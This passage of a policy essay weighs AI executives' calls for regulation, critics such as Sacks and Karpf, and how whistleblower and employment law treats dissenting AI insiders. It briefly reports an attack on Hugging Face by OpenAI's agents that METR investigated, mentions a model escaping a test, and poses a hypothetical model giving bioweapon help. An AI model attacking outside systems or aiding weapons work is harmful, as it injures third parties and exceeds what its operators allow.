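Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because large labs, unlike start-ups, could absorb its fixed costs. His better argument concerns the bill circulating in October, which set its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, or 100 times the threshold.

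The threshold would stay fixed while models grew. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train frontier models grew four- or fivefold a year, and at that rate a 100-fold gap closes in about three years. A start-up's model could therefore count as "frontier" under the law while being three years behind the most advanced models. The European Union already presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, so companies selling there may face the cost anyway, but the threshold in California's law is ten times higher.

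Sacks conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies, so his objection is partly about drafting. Legislators could raise the threshold regularly or exempt companies with little revenue. Either change would leave out some smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about these models.

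The fixed-cost argument also doesn't apply to every part of Amodei's outline. Embedded evaluators and audits cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. But a waiting period costs almost nothing to administer, and companies with more valuable new models lose more from it.

### "You don't need permission"

Sacks also asked why companies that wanted to slow down didn't just do it, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Each lab gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1. A law that made both slow down would give them 3 each.

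If AI companies would all gain from slowing down together, each has a reason to want a rule that burdens it exactly as much as its competitors. The theory of raising rivals' costs doesn't cover this motive. A company's refusal to slow down alone therefore isn't proof that its request for a rule is insincere. But the gain might come from avoiding a disaster, or from spending less on computers and facing less competition. In the second case the agreement would work like a cartel, and the public would pay for it. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making such deals, which is why Dario Amodei says that governments would have to take part.

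Anthropic's six-week delay in training partly supports Sacks, since a lab that can wait that long could probably have slowed down somewhat before anyone passed a law.

### Karpf and the safety critics

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects to letting him design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise them if they get in its way, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay its stock market listing.

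Karpf's most concrete criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of that would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking, while evaluators on similar pay would depend on the industry's money. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

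Karpf also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That was a debatable reading of the September essay, in which Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and it doesn't fit the November essay, in which he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The problem of who pays the evaluators remains. A law could have the government hire them, or pay them from a levy on the companies, but the outline leaves that open.

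Other critics objected more to Anthropic's conduct than to its proposals. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organized a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed out that the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in some circumstances in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark, and some who want AI to develop faster, so the signers can't all have wanted the same remedy.

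Amodei answers that a company at the frontier can pull others toward better practices, in what he calls a "race to the top", though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still far from good enough, so it doesn't justify speeding up the field. Anthropic announced its delay 12 days after the statement. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted it, but the criticism may have affected him.

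### Does Amodei pass the self-interest test?

Most of Amodei's outline passes the first part of the test because it would bind Anthropic at least as tightly as anyone else. The waiting period would burden the labs with the strongest models most, and the government could stop Anthropic's training.

Stanton reports that Amodei also wants stronger limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. There are security reasons for both, but both would also shield Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Limits on the pace of the whole industry might protect Anthropic too, if they preserved the current ranking of companies while it was ahead.

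Anthropic's record is mixed. It has supported some kind of AI law since 2024, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban on state AI laws when that position was unpopular in Washington. But the company also worked to soften California's SB 1047, and it abandoned its pause commitment in February, which suggests that its policies can change when competition gets harder.

The company's spending is only modest evidence. It has given $40 million to a group that supports AI regulation, which would be a sensible investment if the rules suited it. Its voluntary steps are harder to explain as self-interest. Six weeks is a substantial delay when, as Amodei notes, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is a much smaller sacrifice, at most about a quarter as long as the wait he wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day of the second essay, according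 to Parekh, so investors evidently didn't think he was conceding much. They may also have thought that Congress wouldn't pass the law.

Legislators could therefore weigh the proposals separately. For the waiting period and the power to block training, it seems fair to assume that a company in Anthropic's position would endorse about 5% of unnecessary rules, between the 2% for an insider with nothing to gain and the 10% for one who might profit. Its endorsement would then raise a legislator's belief that the rules are needed from 30% to about 63%. For a crackdown on distillation, 10% looks more appropriate and may be too low.

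### When nearly everyone asks

In the original example, one insider's endorsement raised belief in a rule from 30% to 81%, and two independent endorsements raised it to 98%. Whether five leading labs would be more convincing still depends on why they agree.

Suppose five labs decide independently which proposed rules to endorse, and each endorses 20% of the necessary ones and 2% of the unnecessary ones. Suppose also that the labs share a commercial reason to want one proposed rule in 50, and all five endorse it whether or not the public needs it.

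| Labs that endorse the rule | Chance that it is necessary |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One | 66% |
| Two | 96% |
| All five | 30% |

Five labs would independently endorse the same necessary rule about once in 3,000 times. When all five agree, the reason is almost always a shared commercial interest, so the legislator learns nothing from their agreement. The table exaggerates this, because in practice a commercial interest rarely unites every company, and some companies did stay out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented in September, though Nvidia sells chips to all the competing AI companies and would lose from a slowdown.

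The calculation also leaves out the leaders' own explanation for agreeing, that they have all seen the same alarming evidence. If that is why they agree, their agreement means a great deal, but legislators would do better to examine the evidence than to count the leaders. The Hugging Face attack is particularly useful here because METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, investigated it, so even legislators who distrust every AI executive can read about what the agents did.

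Another drawback of unanimity is that the statements most leaders support are the least specific. "Pacing" can mean anything from a hotline with China to a legal ban on training. Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk predicts this vagueness from speakers whose interests differ from the listener's. Legislators can learn more from Amodei's outline than from the joint positions, although it has only one author.

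### Why Congress hasn't acted

The main obstacle has been the president. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress throughout 2026, and ABC News reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson was largely deferring to the White House. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted Sacks as saying concern about AI was "becoming a panic". The dissenters had a text and a crisis of sorts, but they lacked the presidential support that Aldrich had from Roosevelt and Volcker had from Obama.

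Congress also struggles to pass anything. Republican Senator Rick Scott, asked about AI, listed election security and the budget as things that Congress hadn't managed either. Democratic Senator Mark Warner said that it never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, while the House prepared to vote on protecting residents from the cost of data centers. Electricity costs are more visible to voters, who get a bill every month, than risks such as a model escaping from a test.

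AI company leaders also agree less about the rules they want than about the risks they warn of. A federal law has to settle whether states may set stricter rules, and Amodei disagrees on this with investors who have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. A legislator who supports Amodei's plan would therefore please one part of the industry and anger another. Critics on the left don't want the companies to write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for opposing regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

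Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has said AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters of a law would need dozens of Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate, having seen how inaction hurt them.

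## What dissent costs, and whom the law protects

Dario Amodei can ask Congress to restrain his own company without much fear for his job, because he and Anthropic's other founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Other dissenters are easier to punish. An engineer can lose shares worth several years' salary, and a company can lose its government contracts. American law protects some of them quite well if they report a crime or a grave danger to the right authority. It does much less for someone who simply thinks the industry is lobbying for a bad law.

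### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Until May 2024 it asked people who left to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose units they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, puts the value of Kokotajlo's units at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put it at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his units, but the law had given him little help.

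A private company keeps power over shares its employees have already earned. The shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so employees often depend on sales that the company organizes, and the company can decide who takes part. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives AI companies unusual leverage over their staff.

In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employee agreements. According to the National Law Review, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements, according to *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's CITP.

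Kokotajlo also described a harm to everyone who relies on a company's research. He told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish work on the risks of very advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, the people running the company's political strategy also influenced what legislators could learn from its scientists.

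### Losing the job

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack.

The three published a letter on October 8, and they give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak wrote that the company told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any company secrets. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for recruiting and that the IT department never acted on her request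 to remove it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a technology news site.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it fired the researchers for a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company's claim that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with the evaluator. OpenAI told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company hasn't published its evidence, and METR declined to comment.

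Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have a sensible rule about sharing files and enforce it more strictly against people whose outside contacts annoy it. OpenAI's earlier disputes were similar. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company dismissed in 2024, said it had formally warned him for sending the board a memo about espionage. In January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

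American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee who sues for retaliation usually has to show that a legally protected report contributed to the decision. Conversations with METR, a private nonprofit that evaluates AI models, probably wouldn't count, because the California laws that protect such reports cover those made inside the company or to the government. Employees who help outside evaluators therefore probably lack this protection, even though legislators who distrust AI companies depend on those evaluators.

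### Private arbitration

Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director who testified to the Senate in 2025, has spent more than a year in a private dispute with Meta. Her severance agreement required disputes to go to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a court, usually in private. The arbitrator issued a preliminary order barring her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. Press reports in 2025 said each serious breach of the agreement would cost her $50,000.

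In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta, arguing that the gag order violated her right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. In August she asked a federal judge to throw it out. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout. Each breach would cost her $50,000, so 16 breaches would cost more than the payout.

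Her free speech argument is difficult because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies like Meta. An employee who signs a promise of silence has usually given up a freedom that the Constitution never protected against an employer.

### Pressure from the government

The First Amendment can protect a company from government punishment, as Anthropic found in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025 and refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on February 26. In early March the department declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered its products removed from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic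 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on military AI. But on September 25 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

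The dispute concerned a contract, and Anthropic wasn't asking for a new law. But a company deciding whether to oppose the administration on regulation will probably notice that it can lose the government as a customer even if it wins the argument about free speech.

### What the law protects employees for

No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has usually protected particular kinds of report after a scandal, and the strongest protections cover reports of securities violations.

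| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower program | Almost any individual | Securities violations | The SEC |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law | The government, or managers |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers' employees who handle serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers |
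| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, board members | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Authorities or the company, and the public as a last resort |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and specific dangers | Regulators, Congress, or managers |

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Someone who gave up $2 million of shares, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, would need a penalty of about $7 million to $20 million to break even. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, so a gagging agreement violates the rule even if it never silences anyone. One case under the rule led to an $18 million penalty. The rule also covers private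 companies such as Monolith Resources, an energy company that the SEC fined $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, also bars companies listed on a stock exchange from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud. Anthropic's employees gained that protection in November 2026, and OpenAI's don't have it yet. But none of these protections helps an employee whose warning has nothing to do with investors.

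California's general law is broader, because it covers reports of a violation of any law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for people at frontier AI companies, but notes that it doesn't cover serious dangers that break no law. SB 53 fills part of that gap by protecting reports of catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It forbids contracts that would prevent such reports and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for them. But it protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer in another department who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on other laws.

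The European Union's directive protects shareholders and board members as well as workers, and since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger is imminent. It is unclear how much the directive would help a researcher in San Francisco, since national courts in Europe enforce it.

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Federal employees have used that standard for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither measure had become law by late August.

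Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter from whistleblower groups arguing that federal preemption of state AI laws would weaken whistleblower protections. A broad enough preemption law could remove SB 53's protections along with its safety rules. The investors campaigning for preemption would then have made it riskier, intentionally or not, for insiders to contradict them.

### Political opinions

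None of these laws protects an employee for saying that the industry's lobbying is wrong, but California has a separate law that can. Sections 1101 and 1102 of its Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to fire them to change those activities. The OpenAI employees who funded opponents of the company president's super PAC were therefore safer in California than they would have been in many other states. The sections don't protect leaking, and their application to someone whose job is to present the company's political views is less clear.

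Executives have less room to dissent. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors and officers owe the company a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in its interest and bars them from using its confidential information for their own purposes. The duty doesn't oblige a chief executive to follow a trade association. Courts rarely overrule a decision that informed directors made in good faith, so a board can support a costly regulation if it thinks the company will benefit in the long run.

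An executive who disagrees with the board can argue in private or resign. One who goes to the press can expect to be fired, and many executive contracts let the company cancel severance pay and unvested shares over conduct that harms it. Much of the duty of loyalty ends when an executive leaves, but the duty to keep company secrets does not. A former executive can therefore usually voice opinions but cannot publish the confidential documents that would support them, and a non-disparagement agreement may bar the opinions too.

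### Partners and shareholders

A venture capital partner who dissents publicly relies mainly on a private agreement with the other partners for protection. The partners usually take about 20% of a fund's profits, and each earns a share of that over several years. If a $1 billion fund doubles its money, the partners get $200 million, and one with a 5% share would get $10 million. A partner who leaves after earning 60% of that share loses the other $4 million. If the agreement also cancels earned shares for disparaging the firm, the whole $10 million is at risk.

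Delaware courts tend to enforce such agreements. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court let the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald withhold money from former partners who had gone to work for competitors. That case was about competition, but the court stressed that partners are free to agree on their own terms, and that reasoning would also make a penalty for public criticism harder to challenge.

A partner with real control over the firm usually isn't an employee, so most employment protections, including California's rule on political activity, probably don't apply. A partner who sits on a start-up's board also owes the start-up loyalty and confidentiality. John O'Farrell's essay about Andreessen Horowitz relied on public figures, which is the safest course for a former partner whatever the agreement says.

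Ordinary shareholders of listed companies have the most freedom to dissent. They owe the company almost nothing and can criticize its politics whenever they like, but they usually know only what it publishes.

### One campaign, two insiders

Suppose a Californian AI developer and a venture capital firm pay for advertisements against a state safety-testing law, claiming that testing would cost every start-up $5 million a year. The estimate in a confidential memo is $200,000. A safety researcher at the developer and a partner in the firm have both read the memo, and both know that the developer's newest model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon in an internal test.

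| What they might disclose | Safety researcher | Venture partner |
|---|---|---|
| To the public: "I oppose this campaign", with only public facts | Lawful, and California limits what the employer can do about it | Usually lawful, but the firm may be able to remove the partner and cancel unearned profits |
| To a newspaper: the memo's $200,000 estimate | Probably breaks a confidentiality agreement, with no whistleblower protection | The same, and probably breaks a duty to the other partners |
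| To the state attorney general: the failed test | Protected by SB 53 if it shows a catastrophic danger | Not covered by SB 53 |
| To the SEC: evidence that the developer told investors the model had passed | Protected from retaliation, with a possible award | Confidentiality agreements can't prevent the report, and an award is possible |

The memo would help legislators most in judging the campaign, but neither insider can safely release it. Misleading advertisements about the cost of a bill are usually legal, and the estimate reveals no danger, so no whistleblower law protects an insider who discloses it. A legislative committee could demand the memo, but only if its staff knew to ask for it.

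The law protects the researcher better for disclosing the failed test than for disclosing the memo. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent disasters, but it is less helpful to a legislature that wants to know whether an industry's political claims are true.

### Why companies keep secrets

Companies have good reasons for some of this confidentiality. Training methods can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, a description of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker, and test records may contain users' private messages. Leaks can also make it harder for staff to write frankly. After Frances Haugen's leak, Meta's lawyers began screening research. An employee who leaks a document may have misunderstood it or have a grudge, and a company that can't trust its staff will show its safety reports to fewer of them.

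These reasons justify protecting information better than they justify banning criticism. A non-disparagement agreement covers opinions, including ones based entirely on public facts. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but not for giving it to a reporter.

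### Proposals to close the gap

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because many of the risks they feared came from legal activity. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to stop taking away critics' earned financial benefits, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who released confidential information about risks after other methods had failed. The signers accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets.

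OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for accusing the company of recklessness but offering few details. The signers blamed their confidentiality agreements, a plausible explanation that readers cannot check.

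The most detailed proposals since then concern the federal bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the bill would require employees to show both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. A company could form a committee, do nothing else, and argue that it had responded. They would drop that requirement.

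The bill would award double back pay to an employee who wins a retaliation case, but it doesn't mention shares. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year, loses $2 million of shares, and wins after two years without work. Double back pay comes to $1.2 million, so the researcher is still worse off unless the court also compensates for the shares. Gitau and colleagues want the law to require that compensation. They also want it to presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, and to fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

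They also want to protect outside evaluators with access to a company's systems, and to protect workers' visas, since an immigrant who loses a job may have to leave the country. Like Sayidali and colleagues, they would ban agreements that discourage reports, as the SEC does. The current bill would only stop companies from enforcing such agreements against people who had already spoken. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

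These changes would help the safety researcher, but not the venture partner or an executive who only disagrees about policy. One reason not to protect those two is that a company has to be able to choose who speaks for it. Another is that wealthy partners can usually bear the risk.

Protection would also make each dissenter a little less convincing, because dissenters would risk less by speaking out. Suppose protection raises insiders' endorsement rates in the earlier example from 20% to 40% for necessary rules and from 2% to 8% for unnecessary ones. The probability that an endorsed rule is necessary then falls from 81% to about 68%. But out of 1,000 proposed rules, a legislator who follows the endorsements now passes 120 necessary rules and 56 unnecessary ones, instead of 60 and 14. If passing an unnecessary rule is as bad as rejecting a necessary one, the legislator does better overall.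 A large enough rise in careless or self-interested endorsements would reverse that result.

Legislators could make it illegal to cancel someone's earned shares or profits because they criticized a company's political activity using public information. This narrow reform would protect opinions without weakening confidentiality rules. Executives would still risk dismissal, and partners might still lose profits they hadn't yet earned. Pension funds and universities, which supply much of venture capital's money, could ask for the same protection in a firm's partnership agreements before they invest, without waiting for a law.

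## Giving credible dissent more weight without handing policy to insiders

Protecting people who speak out does little good if officials judge them instead of checking their claims. In 2000 Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm, began telling the SEC that the financier Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. In 2005 he sent the agency a memo listing about 30 warning signs. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had discounted him because he was not an insider or a customer, worked for a competitor, and might want a reward. Nobody asked the clearing house whether it held the shares Madoff claimed to keep there for his clients. It did not, and the fraud lasted until December 2008.

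A regulator could dismiss an AI executive as regulators dismissed Markopolos, though he wasn't dissenting from his industry's politics. It could also believe an impressive executive without checking. Several institutions help officials test insiders' claims without handing insiders the decision, though few were designed with AI in mind.

### Hearings and subpoenas

A congressional committee can question a dissenter under oath alongside the trade association's witness. It can also subpoena documents, which usually settle more questions than testimony does, though they get less attention.

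In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher. Saunders testified that there were long periods when security flaws would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's security records could have shown whether this was true, but no public subpoena followed, so the senators had only his word.

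The Senate went further with Backpage, a classified advertising site that claimed to screen out advertisements for child prostitution. A subcommittee subpoenaed its records in 2015, and when the chief executive refused, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. The documents showed that the company had deleted words suggesting that the person for sale was a child, then published the advertisements. Most big internet companies opposed a 2017 bill to remove websites' legal immunity in such cases, but Oracle, which sells business software and had little to lose, endorsed it. The industry's main association dropped its opposition after some changes, and Congress passed the bill in 2018. By early 2021, federal prosecutors had used its new criminal provision only once, so strong evidence doesn't guarantee a useful law.

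The majority party normally chooses most of the witnesses at a congressional hearing, so a committee chair can leave out dissenters or invite several, depending on whether the chair favors regulation. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, compiles data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, or about ten witnesses per hearing. Their book, *Hearings on the Hill*, argues that partisanship and close competition for power shape what information legislators collect, which lets party leaders and interest groups influence it. Nonpartisan staff might help by listing the witnesses' factual disagreements and the records that would settle them.

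Even a good hearing may not change much. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, found that hearings reduced improper federal payments, but only by a small amount compared with the size of the problem.

In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They could only ask because their party was in the minority, but from January 2027 Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the company's records on the three researchers it dismissed.

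### Confidential channels

Pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976. Two years earlier, a TWA airliner had crashed near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach to the airport. United Airlines had warned its pilots about the same misunderstanding after a near miss six weeks before the crash, but nobody had warned TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's license, so NASA collects the reports and removes the names before sharing them. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have filed more than two million reports. A similar system for AI could let an engineer describe a near miss without accusing anybody of breaking the law.

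The European Union has a narrower channel for AI. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report breaches of the AI Act anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The inbox is important because a regulator can't test a claim very far without questioning the person who made it. Shareholders and members of management bodies can also use the tool, as Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, so it is open to dissenting directors. The Commission launched it in November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, but legal protection for its users began only in August 2026. Anyone who reported a company in the eight months before then risked retaliation without that protection.

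California's system under SB 53 is more secretive. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't get incident reports through records requests and that legislators and the governor may see redacted versions. Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what a report will lead to. The state's first annual summary of safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Secrecy protects sources, but it also hides whether officials act on reports. The state could publish how many reports it received, how quickly it answered them and what it did, without identifying anyone.

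Confidential channels can also attract too many reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

### Who paid, and who agreed

A legislator who hears from a trade association rarely knows how many of its members agree with it. The EU Transparency Register helps only partly. Organizations generally have to join it before they can meet European commissioners and other senior officials, and they declare roughly how much they spend on lobbying, which laws they want to influence and which associations they belong to. But they write their own entries, and the main penalty for a false one is removal. A legislator can learn from the register that a company belongs to an association that opposed part of the AI Act, but not whether the company shared that view.

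US associations that lobby generally have to name members that pay more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and actively help plan it. A federal appeals court upheld this rule in 2009 against a First Amendment challenge by the National Association of Manufacturers. A broader rule might fail in court, because in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state.

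Associations could make a modest improvement by explaining, when they testify on a bill, how they adopted their position, and by letting any member record a public dissent. Total could then have disagreed with the American Petroleum Institute about methane without leaving it. Associations might respond by taking vaguer positions or handing unpopular lobbying to a new group with few members.

The Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit, has tried to get companies to disclose their election spending voluntarily. Its 2020 model code, written with a research center at the Wharton business school, covers payments that trade associations and nonprofits could spend on elections, and calls for boards to oversee them. The center also ranks large listed companies on their disclosure. The code is nonbinding and focuses on the company's money, but the center's president, Bruce Freed, told Fearn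 that boards should also consider the risk to a company's reputation when its executives' personal donations overlap with its regulatory interests. Greg Brockman's gift to Leading the Future fits that description. Campaign Legal Center wants laws that make election money easier to trace. Such laws would also have to cover nonprofits that support AI regulation, such as Public First Action.

In 2022, investors led by the Swedish pension fund AP7, BNP Paribas Asset Management and the Church of England Pensions Board wrote a standard for climate lobbying. Companies that follow it compare the lobbying of each trade association they belong to with the Paris agreement, publish the results and explain what they will do about any conflict. Shell did an early review of this kind in 2019. But companies assess their own associations and can remain members even when they find a conflict. AI also lacks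 a goal like the one in the Paris agreement, so investors would first have to agree on what to compare AI lobbying with.

### Letters with verified signatures

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Early versions had fake signatures, including one from Xi Jinping, and the institute had to stop displaying new names while it checked them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused.

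Later organizers checked that signers worked at AI companies but let them withhold their names. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). An anonymous signature showed where employees stood just as well as a named one, provided that readers trusted the check.

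| Letter | Signers | Signers who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon employees criticizing their company's use of AI, November 2025 | More than 1,000 | All |
| Google and OpenAI employees on military AI, February 2026 | More than 450 | About half |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% |

The figures come from Paoli's *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (2025), Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, and akrolsmir. People seem to have signed more openly when their employers minded less. The Amazon letter attacked the employer, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the July letter. Three letters are too few to prove this, and the organizers may have given different instructions, but the share of anonymous signers could be a rough measure of how safe employees feel.

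Verified signatures show that some people inside a company hold a view, but they don't show that the view is right. Anonymous signers have to trust whoever checks their identity, since a hacker or a court order could expose the list. Organizers can reduce that risk by deleting the records after checking them. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, recruits lab employees for its survey through routes it has already verified, so it can avoid collecting some identifying information.

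### Lawyers and investor coalitions

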